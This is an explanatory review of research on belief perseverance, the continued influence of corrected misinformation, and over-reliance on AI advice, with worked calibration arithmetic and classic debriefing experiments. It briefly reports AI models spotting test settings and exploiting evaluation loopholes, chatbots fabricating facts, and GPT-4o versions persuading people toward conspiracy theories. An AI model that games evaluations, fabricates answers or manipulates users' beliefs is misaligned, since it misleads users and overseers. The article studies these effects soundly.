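# Why discredited claims about AI persist and why people over-trust AI systems

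## What makes a claim discredited and trust excessive

A discredited claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about what AI systems can do, or how safe they are, that lacks published support because researchers have refuted the evidence, an author or publisher has withdrawn it, or it never existed. People often keep using such claims, whether they are favorable or unfavorable to AI. Over-trust in AI means expecting a system to be more reliable than the available evidence warrants, and it leads people to accept outputs they have reason to doubt. Psychologists were studying both habits long before chatbots existed, in experiments on belief and correction and on people who work with automated aids.

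In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned a doctoral student's paper that reported large gains in materials discovery from an AI tool, but journalists and economists had already repeated the result in articles that readers can still find. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment on over-trust in which 199 people were asked six multiple-choice questions and shown a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six for every participant. A web-search button sat below the chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages that people opened. Eighty-two participants consulted a source other than an AI system on all six questions, and 63 never did. Some of those 63 used another AI tool or questioned the chatbot further, but 13% of all participants consulted nothing beyond the answer they were shown. The researchers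 had already excluded people who rushed through the survey agreeing with everything.

### Five conditions of a claim

Refuting a claim means producing evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were true. In the experiment just described, participants went on accepting wrong answers with the search button in view. This refutes the strong form of the claim, made by some people, that chatbot errors stop mattering once users can search the web alongside the chatbot.

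A retraction is a public statement by an author, publisher or institution that people should no longer rely on a finding. It removes support for the finding without necessarily establishing a different one. The materials-discovery paper is an example, because nobody has shown that AI tools fail to speed up the search for materials.

Other claims never had any support. The best-known examples are court cases that a chatbot invented and a lawyer then cited in a court filing. Another example comes from one of the six questions that Yazan and colleagues used, which was about which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot's wrong answer named BlackRock.

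A superseded claim had good support when it was made but no longer describes current systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The ten-minute figure was accurate in early 2025 but is now out of date, and the half-hour figure, from February 2026, will age in the same way. Findings about people who use AI also go out of date, such as the result of METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take all the questions for their study from a public collection that two chatbots had both answered badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them.

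A disputed claim is one on which competent people still read the evidence differently. One example is the claim that showing users an explanation of an AI system's advice helps them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tabulates 29 comparisons. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and the human alone. In five they did, and in three it was unclear whether the explanations helped, because AI advice without them worked as well. Fok and Weld argue that explanations work only when they let the user check the answer, but that is their theory of the pattern, and it is too early to call the broader claim discredited.

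A claim counts as discredited if it has been refuted or retracted, or was never supported. Superseded and disputed claims do not count, though people often treat them as discredited in an argument.

A discredited claim can still be true. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. A study is then published whose result is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. If the author later admits inventing the data, the reader should return to 20%, not zero, because the reasons for the original estimate still stand. Refuting the claim takes evidence against it. Starting from the same 20%, a sound study whose result is six times as likely if the claim is false would lower the odds to 1 to 24, or 4%.

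The same arithmetic gives a standard for judging whether a discredited claim has persisted. A reader who stays near 60% after the admission believes the claim more strongly than the evidence supports, unless the reader does so because two other sound studies reach the same conclusion.

### Where a claim persists

For example, a manager might read that an AI tool doubles engineers' output and later learn that the author made up the data. She might still believe the claim or use it in her reasoning, and it might still appear in print. Each possibility needs a different test.

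Suppose someone reads a paper claiming that an AI tool doubles output, then learns that the evidence was worthless. To test whether she still believes the claim, an experimenter asks her how likely it is to be true and compares her answer with the answers of people who never saw the paper. The comparison is needed because those people will also give the claim some chance of being true. If she rates it as more likely than they do, she shows what psychologists call *belief perseverance*.

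She may instead say, sincerely, that the paper was a fraud, and then plan next year's hiring as though each engineer were about to do the work of two. This is the *continued influence effect*, in which people keep reasoning from misinformation after receiving, and often accepting, its correction. Asking her directly about the paper would not reveal the effect, so an experimenter has to ask a question whose answer depends on the claim without mentioning the claim itself.

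A claim can persist in published text even when nobody believes it. The doubled-output figure, for example, can stay in a company brochure after everyone at the company has stopped believing it. For research papers, the usual evidence of persistence is citations dated after the retraction, but a raw count overstates the problem. Some of those citations report the retraction or criticise the work, and some come from papers already in press when the notice appeared. A citation shows persistence only if it endorses the finding and appears in a paper whose authors had time to learn of the retraction.

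### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) called inappropriate reliance on automation *misuse* and the rejection of its capabilities *disuse*. They acknowledged that reliance comes in degrees and that treating it as yes-or-no is a simplification.

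Trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour, often go together. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex, or its situations too unpredictable, for users to understand it completely. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, which also depends on time pressure, perceived risk and users' confidence in their own judgement. For example, a clerk with forty files to clear before five o'clock may follow a system she doesn't trust.

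*Calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how often it is right. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, write that drivers who distrust automated driving keep control when the system could have driven more efficiently, while drivers who overtrust it endanger themselves and others.

People cannot tell good outputs from bad ones by relying on a general level of trust, whether high or low. Yazan and colleagues measured each participant's trust in chatbots for finding information. With other factors held constant, a participant one standard deviation higher in trust had about twice the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, and about 1.7 times the odds when it was right. Across all questions, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy, because the gains when the chatbot was right and the losses when it was wrong cancelled out.

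Reliance therefore needs a measure for each kind of error:

- over-reliance $= P(\text{accept} \mid \text{output wrong})$, the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts;
- under-reliance $= P(\text{reject} \mid \text{output right})$, the share of right outputs that a person rejects.

### What a high over-reliance rate leaves open

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and its user, working alone, 70%. If she accepts everything, she is right 90% of the time, and her over-reliance is 100%, the worst possible score. Now suppose that she can spot half of the assistant's errors, never rejects a correct output, and solves the cases she has spotted at her usual 70%. Her accuracy is

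$$0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.935.$$

More generally, if $o$ is her over-reliance and $u$ her under-reliance, and she gets 70% of all rejected cases right, her accuracy is $0.9(1-u) + 0.7\,[0.9u + 0.1(1-o)]$. Here is how a few policies compare.

| What the user does | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Rejects half the outputs at random | 50% | 50% | 80% |
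| Accepts 60% of wrong outputs, rejects 20% of right ones | 60% | 20% | 87.4% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Spots half the errors, rejects nothing correct | 50% | 0% | 93.5% |

The user with no over-reliance has the lowest accuracy. Two users have the same over-reliance rate, 50%, but their accuracy differs by 13.5 points. Someone who has been rejecting outputs at random can go from 80% to 90% accuracy by accepting everything. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier conference paper by Schoeffer's group, also describes how people who adhere "blindly" to more of the advice can become more accurate without becoming better at judging it.

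Checking can also lower accuracy. If the user who spots half the errors also rejects more than about 13% of the correct outputs, she falls below the 90% she would get by accepting every output. The assumption that she answers 70% of the spotted cases correctly is probably too high, since an assistant may well fail on the questions that people find hard. At 30%, she would reach only 91.5% overall, even if she rejected no correct outputs. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the number of ordinary web pages that participants opened did not predict their accuracy. The researchers had picked questions on which search results mislead, so this is weak evidence about checking in general, but it does show that checking can fail to improve accuracy.

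Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed a contradiction in published experiments that the 87.4% row illustrates. In 1,000 cases, the user in that row makes 126 errors: 60 by accepting wrong outputs, 54 by rejecting right outputs and then failing alone, and 12 by rejecting wrong outputs and failing anyway. Over-reliance is her largest source of error. Yet accepting more outputs would help her, because she would make only 100 errors if she accepted them all.

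Guo and colleagues propose to judge people against a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own, and over-reliance as following it more often than the rational decision-maker would. They divide her lost accuracy into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. If nothing lets the 70% user tell the assistant's errors from its correct answers, accepting everything is the best she can do, so she does not over-rely by their definition.

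Fok and Weld similarly argue that reliance should be judged by what a person could have known when deciding. If reliance is appropriate only when the accepted output proves correct, nobody can judge a decision until the result is known. Decisions to follow the same advice on two identical loan applications could also be judged differently because one borrower defaulted. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person could expect the AI to do better than she would. Someone who is right 60% of the time chooses well by deferring to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system errs. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines over- and under-reliance by a similar comparison, but its example of under-reliance, a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis, is based on the result.

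Whether a user's trust is excessive depends on what she could have known. If she could easily have found the system's errors but accepted every answer without checking, she was less accurate than she could have been. A high over-reliance rate therefore does not by itself prove that trust was unreasonable. To show that, an experimenter also needs to measure how accurate the person is alone, how accurate the system is, and how well the person could have distinguished the system's errors from its correct answers.

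### Why published rates are hard to compare

Researchers disagree on how to calculate rates of over- and under-reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways to classify what people do with advice. Their formula for over-reliance counts the correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, then divides by all cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. It reports that AI advice misled teams 1.7% of the times they had started out right, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped.

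The same behaviour can produce very different over-reliance rates, depending on the denominator. Suppose the earlier user who accepts everything handles 1,000 cases, her errors are independent of the assistant's, and their wrong answers never coincide. She accepts all 100 wrong outputs, so her over-reliance is 100% as a share of wrong outputs. In 70 of those cases, she was right at first. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those 70 cases by the 370 disagreements, which gives 19%. *AI, Take the Wheel* divides them by the 700 cases in which she was right at first, which gives 10%.

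Whichever formula is used, acceptance is hard to interpret because the person may have followed the AI or may have reached the same answer unaided, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Researchers commonly address this by collecting an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that first answer to separate people who abandon a correct answer for bad advice from those who were already wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that people who have committed to one may cling to it.

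### Reliability as a claim

People can keep believing that a system is reliable after the evidence no longer supports it. This can happen because a developer changes the model after it was tested, or because a test turns out to have measured the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A user may also be right about a system's accuracy without good evidence. If she expects 90% accuracy because of a test that has since been withdrawn, and the system happens to be right 90% of the time, she is well calibrated but still trusts it more than the evidence allows.

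People can also keep a low opinion of AI after the evidence for it no longer applies. Participants in the chatbot experiment who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer even when it was right. The researchers did not trace the source of those opinions, but they may plausibly have come from memories of older, weaker chatbots.

People can also come to believe a system's errors. A participant who accepted the answer about BlackRock may have left the experiment believing in a fund that never existed. Unless someone corrects her, she may repeat the error in her writing, where readers will see a human source.

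## Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated belief perseverance in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, then later admitted that they had chosen this feedback at random. Participants understood and accepted the admission, but those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed.

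In the second experiment, observers watched participants do the task and listened to the debriefing, in which an experimenter revealed the deception. After an "outcome" debriefing, in which the experimenters explained only that the scores were arbitrary, both participants and observers kept much of their first impression. In a "process" debriefing, the experimenters also discussed how such impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Ross and his colleagues found that this generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves.

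### Two invented firefighters

People care about their own abilities, so these results might reflect self-regard more than a general feature of belief. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) therefore used a question in which hardly anyone has a stake, whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. They gave Stanford undergraduates two short case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Each included the man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky choice and a cautious one. In half of the booklets the successful firefighter made the risky choices, and in the other half he made the cautious ones.

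Of the seventy students in the first experiment, sixty read the cases, said what relationship they saw, and wrote a page explaining it. The other ten saw no cases. Forty of the sixty then read in a debriefing that the experimenters had invented either the men's success records or their answers to the dilemmas, that other students had received cases showing the opposite relationship, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship.

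Everyone then anonymously gave their personal beliefs. For one question, they estimated the percentage of choices that would be risky if good and bad firefighters faced five new dilemmas. Students who had seen no cases put good firefighters 19.4 percentage points above bad ones. Debriefed students put them 31.7 points above if they had read about a successful risk-taker, and 5.5 points below if they had read about a successful cautious man. So both debriefed groups still differed from students who had never seen the evidence.

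Students who received no debriefing were further apart, at 41.8 and −10.9, so about 70% of the gap survived the debriefing. When Anderson and colleagues combined this question with two similar ones, they could not distinguish the debriefing's effect from chance. With only ten undebriefed students on each side, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Their second experiment did find one. Its 60 students, ten in each of six conditions, were told in the debriefing that everything in the cases was fictitious. This time only some students wrote an explanation. The table gives the students' answers to the question about new dilemmas, again as the figure for good firefighters minus the figure for bad ones.

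| Condition | Successful man took risks | Successful man was cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no debriefing | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| No explanation, debriefing | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

The debriefing removed more than half of the gap among students who had not written an explanation, but only about a sixth of it among those who had. The other two questions showed the same pattern less clearly. On one, the effect of explaining was not statistically significant by itself, and on the other, the gap was no longer reliable among debriefed students who had written nothing. No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so the study cannot rule out that explaining strengthened the belief in the first place instead of protecting it from the debriefing.

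The students appear to have believed the debriefing. When the experimenters interviewed them afterwards, they could all describe it accurately and none voiced any doubt about it. They thought it didn't matter that the cases were fake, because the relationship they had read about seemed to be the correct one. Several even worried that the version of the study presenting the opposite relationship would fail, because nobody could believe it.

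A second possible explanation is that students were only being consistent with what they had written before the debriefing. Anderson and colleagues reply that an earlier study with the same materials left out the question about what relationship students saw, and the students' beliefs still persisted.

### Explanations that outlast the data

Anderson and colleagues propose that someone who notices a pattern and asks why it holds will construct a causal story, choosing parts that fit what she has seen. Students who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a firefighter who enters the flames to save a family while his timid colleague stands by. Those who had read the opposite described one who weighs the dangers before acting, while a rash colleague rushes in and endangers everyone.

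Neither explanation mentions the two men in the case histories, so the participant's explanation still makes the relationship seem likely after she learns that the cases were fictional. The debriefing gives her no new pattern to explain, so nothing prompts her to think of the rival explanation.

What the students wrote provides some evidence for this. In the first experiment, some of them misunderstood the task and restated how the two cases illustrated the relationship, without giving a general reason for it. They put in as much effort as the others, but the exercise did not seem to make them hold on to the belief more strongly. The second experiment showed only a weak correlation of this kind, which could have been chance. Anderson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people explained an event that might happen in someone's life and then judged it more likely, even though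 they had been given no false evidence.

The same thing could easily happen to the manager who read that an AI tool doubles engineers' output. She may have come up with her own explanation, that the tool takes over routine code and frees engineers for design. Her explanation sounds just as sensible after the author admits inventing the data.

### Whether an explanation counts as evidence

Some of her remaining belief may be justified. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even worthless data can help a person notice a real causal mechanism or remember sound evidence she had underrated. They also think it is sensible to resist challenges to a theory that several independent sources support.

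Suppose that the manager starts at a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. The paper reports a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, a *likelihood ratio* of 4. Her odds become 4 to 1:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times 4 = 4, \qquad \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8.$$

When the author confesses, she should divide by the same 4 and return to 0.5. But suppose that she treats her own explanation as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Then her odds are 2 to 1, and her belief comes to rest at

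$$\frac{2}{2+1} \approx 0.67.$$

If the explanation justifies that ratio, she has fully corrected for the fraud and kept only what she learned by thinking. An experimenter who compared her with people who never saw the paper would still record belief perseverance.

But a ratio of 2 would be right only if she were twice as likely to think of such a convincing explanation when the claim is true as when it is false. The firefighter experiments are strong evidence against this. Students were randomly assigned to read one version or the other, and those in each group readily produced a reason for what they had read. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students first believed. If people can explain a claim 95% of the time whether it is true or false, then having explained it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the manager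 should go back to 0.5.

A second manager read an equally fraudulent paper reporting that the tool does *not* double output. Her probability that it does fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and she explained the result by the hours that engineers lose to fixing the tool's mistakes. After the confession, she returned only to 0.33. The two managers' average is still 0.5, so surveying both and averaging their answers would not reveal a problem. But whether or not the tool doubles output, one manager is now two-thirds of the way from the truth and the other one-third. The explanations they took for insight have made them less accurate on average, with a mean squared error of $(4/9+1/9)/2 \approx 0.28$, against 0.25 if both had returned to 0.5.

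The same goes for remembered evidence. Someone who searches her memory only for cases that support a claim will usually find a few, and would have found a few for the opposite claim as well.

A narrower version of the defence holds. If the manager tries to explain both results and finds one explanation far more convincing, that difference may be informative, particularly if she knows the work well. The debriefed students had no reason to make that comparison. Anderson and colleagues suggested two ways to prompt it, both still untested in 1980. Researchers could ask people after the debriefing to explain the opposite relationship, or have them list possible reasons for both relationships before they saw any data.

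### When the grounds are forgotten

So far the manager has known exactly which evidence to discount. A year later she may remember only the claim that AI tools double engineers' output, not where she read it. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended people in this position.

1. People rarely keep track of the grounds on which they formed their beliefs.
2. Keeping track of them all would cost too much. Memory is limited, and it would fill up with old perceptions and intermediate steps of reasoning that nobody needs again.
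3. If people had to give up every belief whose justification they had lost, they would have to give up most of what they believe, which is absurd.
4. A person may therefore keep a belief after forgetting its grounds.

According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman holds that a person should give up a belief only when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good, not when she merely lacks reasons. Suppose the manager reads about the fraud but no longer connects the disgraced paper with her belief. She does not think her reasons are bad, so on Harman's view she may keep the belief.

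The first premise is plausible for ordinary life, but it doesn't fit the experiment. In a single session, the firefighter students read the cases and then learned that they were invented. Afterwards they could say exactly what the experimenters had made up, so they don't have the excuse of a person who has forgotten the grounds for her belief.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, disputes the premise that keeping track of one's reasons is too hard. He agrees that people cannot remember all their reasons, but he calls this a practical limit, not one of principle, because a computer can do it easily. When such a program deletes a belief, it uses its records to find the beliefs that depended on it, and deletes any that have no other support. Jon Doyle had already described an existing program of this kind in 1979. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) states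 its rule, which is that the program keeps a belief that loses one justification if an independent one remains, and otherwise abandons it.

Harman's alternative asks people to make their beliefs as a whole more coherent while changing as little as possible. Millgram thinks this is probably harder, though he can't be certain because Harman never defined coherence precisely. Measuring the coherence of a large network of beliefs resembles problems that would remain unmanageable even with bigger or faster computers. In any case, Millgram adds, showing that one method is too hard does not show that its competitor is rational.

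Millgram's objection defeats the comparison between the two methods, but it doesn't change the fact that an ordinary person cannot remember the source of everything she knows. She can still remember that one striking figure came from a particular paper, at least for as long as she plans to use it.

In a recent paper, *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, Papakonstantinou and Lagnado argue that resisting a change of mind is a rational compromise between coherence, accuracy and computational effort, because revising one belief forces adjustments in others. This may well explain why a company holds on to a claim it has built its hiring plans on. It doesn't explain the firefighter results well, since the students had held their belief for only minutes and presumably little else depended on it.

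Feldman objects to the third premise. He had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him when he spoke about the governor. People often acquire a new justification of this sort after losing the original one, so most of their beliefs would pass a rule that requires some present justification. The only beliefs to fail would be ones like his hypothetical conviction that it will be sunny next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, held with no forecast in mind and no record of being right about such things. The manager's belief about AI tools is arguably more like the belief about Sunday's weather than the one about Cuomo, because few people have had their memory for productivity figures tested often enough to know that it is reliable.

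Others defend the same conclusion without relying on Harman's argument. In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath (2007) describes someone who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because her six-year-old son said so. The belief is false, and she had good reason to doubt it when she formed it. She has since forgotten its source, and it now seems to her like everything else she knows about ancient history. McGrath argues that it is rational for her to keep the belief because, from her perspective, she has no more reason to drop it than to drop the rest. He adds that even very strong evidence against her original source need not change this if she has forgotten that it was her source. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported, even after that evidence has faded, because a policy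 of dropping such beliefs would foreseeably make people less accurate.

These arguments fit much of what happens to claims about AI. A reader who took a figure from a withdrawn paper, forgot the paper and missed the withdrawal has not necessarily reasoned badly. But the arguments do not fit someone who knows that her belief came from the fraudulent paper and has just read the confession. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that participants in debriefing experiments are irrational by Harman's own condition, because they have positively learned that their grounds were bad.

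A defender of Harman could reply that the students no longer regarded the case histories as their reason for the belief. They had told the experimenters that the fakery was irrelevant to what they believed, and by then their reason was the story about brave or careful firefighters. If so, they did not believe their reasons were bad, and the condition does not apply. But the belief is then only as good as the story, and students could tell an equally good story for the opposite conclusion.

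### A correction that took belief below its starting point

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report experiments in which none of the discredited belief appears to persist after a correction. They recruited 3,996 Americans across four studies and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only participants who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 continued. A large language model (LLM) then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation.

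The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. When it argued for the theory, participants' belief rose by 13.6 points from an average of about 55, and when it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. Participants' trust in AI also rose, and it rose more among those the model had just misled. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted the theories about as readily and was about as persuasive. In the fourth study, three of four newer models also increased belief in the theories, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions.

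The researchers then corrected every participant assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy, in two stages. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full earlier conversation and instructions to find and rebut each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. The rises in belief after the first conversation are adjusted for starting belief, so the figures do not quite add up. In an example from Costello and colleagues, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the second.

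The content of the corrections can explain the difference, but their speed cannot, since the firefighter experiments also measured belief straight after the debriefing. The firefighter students learned that their evidence was fake and that the experimenters did not know the truth, so they had no other explanation to replace the one they had formed. The second chatbot offered other explanations. For instance, it told the participant worried about chemical spraying that the trails in the sky are contrails. It could usually draw on good evidence, too, since an automated fact-check rated 91% of the conspiracy claims as false.

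The correction therefore both withdrew bad evidence and gave participants evidence against the conspiracies. Only about a quarter of the checkable claims that the first study's chatbot made for the conspiracies were rated clearly false, yet the correction undid the chatbot's entire effect. Withdrawing the false claims alone would probably not have undone all of it.

A person can also end up less confident than they started and still show a good deal of perseverance. The manager stopped at odds of 2 to 1 after the confession because she was still counting her explanation. If she now meets sound evidence that is four times as likely when the claim is false, her odds fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. That is well below the 0.5 she started from, but it would be 0.2 if she had given up the explanation.

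The first study contains a rough comparison of this kind. Participants who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief, while those whom the LLM had misled and then corrected ended 5.8 below. Part of that difference may be a lasting effect of the first conversation. It may also arise because the corrective chatbot had the narrower task of rebutting particular claims and was a different version of GPT-4o. To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed a group that read only the written warning and rated their belief straight afterwards. That group would also have been the closest match to the firefighter students. The study does not show whether the corrected beliefs stayed down, or how people already committed to a conspiracy theory would respond.

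Perseverance is therefore most likely to show when a correction removes the evidence for a claim but leaves people's explanation of it unchallenged. It can be hidden when the correction also gives them reasons to believe the opposite. Someone correcting a fraudulent paper about AI, such as the one on materials discovery, often has no such reasons. A correction that pushed readers below their original estimate would then replace one unsupported belief with another. She can still honestly tell readers how explanations outlast the data behind them, as in the process debriefing of 1975, and ask them to explain the opposite result before they decide what they still believe.

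## Corrections that people accept but do not apply

The firefighter students still held their belief when the experimenters asked about it directly. In the continued influence effect, by contrast, people may remember a correction and state it accurately when asked, but still use the error when they answer a different question.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1994) named the effect in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. They adapted a story from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Participants read a series of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. They learned that a short circuit had occurred near a closet containing cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Several messages later, they learned that the closet had been empty. They then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task, and answered a questionnaire. Some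 questions were about facts in the messages, while others required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes.

*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, with 61 undergraduates, people who received the correction made an average of 3.40 inferences consistent with the paint and gas, against 3.88 for people who received no correction. The difference was not statistically significant. A third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them could recall the shop's stock when asked, but they made an average of only 1.13 such inferences. Remembering paint and gas was therefore not enough to make people use the idea in their inferences; it also had to be a possible cause of the fire.

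When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all participants named the paint and gas. A single direct question would have missed most of that explanation's influence, even among participants who had received no correction.

The second experiment tested a remedy. Its 81 undergraduates each read one of four versions of the story, two of which included a correction. In one, participants learned only that the closet had been empty. In the other, they also learned that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of responses of each kind.

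| What participants read | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone had almost no effect. Participants who also received the arson clue made, on average, only half an inference more than people who had never read about the paint and gas. The latter group still scored above zero because the researchers also counted remarks about carelessness, which anyone might make about a fire.

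However, the arson clue hardly reduced the counts in the last column, which covers references to the materials that participants made without adding that the report was wrong. Some of these references may reflect memory of the messages more than reasoning about the fire, since the count includes the free-recall test. Still, Johnson and Seifert conclude that an alternative cause doesn't necessarily prevent all influence from the incorrect report. In two further experiments in their 1994 article, a plausible alternative again reduced the effect.

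The 1994 article also found that people who received the correction immediately made as many inferences from the error as those who received it later. They must have drawn some of these inferences after learning that the report was false. The problem therefore can't be only that people fail to revise all the conclusions they drew before the correction. If it were, an immediate correction would have worked better, because there would have been fewer conclusions to revise.

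### How large the effect is

In the original warehouse experiment, people who had read the error and its correction differed by about 1.5 standard deviations from people who had never read the error. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and again found the effect. However, they changed the questions so that participants divided ten points among four possible answers. One answer always fitted the error, so the questionnaire itself reminded participants of it.

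Pooled estimates of the influence that misinformation retains after correction vary widely. Chan, Jones, Hall Jamieson and Albarracín combined 52 samples in *Debunking* (2017) and estimated this influence at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. They also found that it was stronger when people had generated their own reasons for the misinformation, as the firefighter students had. Walter and Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020) and found a correlation of only 0.05 in size, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two teams pooled different studies, and their estimates are too far apart for either to be treated as the typical size of the effect.

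The choice of story alone can greatly affect how well a correction works. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) gave some participants the warehouse fire story and others a story about a van crash, in which an early report blamed a drunk driver. A plain correction cut references to the error by a factor of about 3 in the fire story and about 19 in the crash story. The second figure is very uncertain because each condition had only about 20 people, but corrections clearly worked better for the crash. Among people who received the plain correction, 65% of those who read about the fire recalled the correction but still referred to the error at least once, compared with 22% of those who read about the crash.

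That 65% probably overstates the failure of the correction. The fire story in this experiment included a statement that most industrial fires have causes such as machinery, electrical hazards and flammable substances, so a participant who knew the closet was empty could still reasonably have mentioned flammable substances. In the researchers' first experiment, which had 365 participants and no such statement, the figure was 27%.

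Neither experiment included people who had never read the error, so neither shows how often people would have referred to it unprompted. Laurent and colleagues describe a related problem in a 2019 study by the same two researchers. Its comparison group read the correction but not the original report, and the correction named the paint and gas cylinders that had supposedly been in the closet. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read both messages. The correction may have given the comparison group the idea. It may equally have worked completely for the people who read both messages, who then made only the references that anyone who had heard of the materials would make.

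### A gap in the story, or a failure of memory

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers build a connected account of what caused what. The paint and gas explain the explosions and the fumes, and when the correction removes the paint and gas, nothing else in the story explains them. People then prefer a complete account with a false part to an incomplete one. Psychologists call the reader's account a *situation model* or mental model, and they call this explanation the *model-updating account*. It fits both the finding that paint across the street had little influence and the success of the arson clue.

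A competing explanation is that people store both the error and the correction but do not always retrieve both. When people are asked about the fire, the error comes to mind automatically, but remembering that it was withdrawn takes effort. In support of this account, studies have linked stronger continued influence to greater familiarity with the error and to poorer memory for the correction.

High recall of a correction does not rule out the possibility that people fail to retrieve it when they reason. In Johnson and Seifert's second experiment, 95% of the people who received only the correction recalled it, but they were answering questions about whether the messages had contained corrections or contradictions. They may not have thought of it when explaining the fumes. Another comparison in the data counts against retrieval failure as the full explanation. Only 75% of the people who also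 received the arson clue recalled the correction, yet they reasoned from the error much less.

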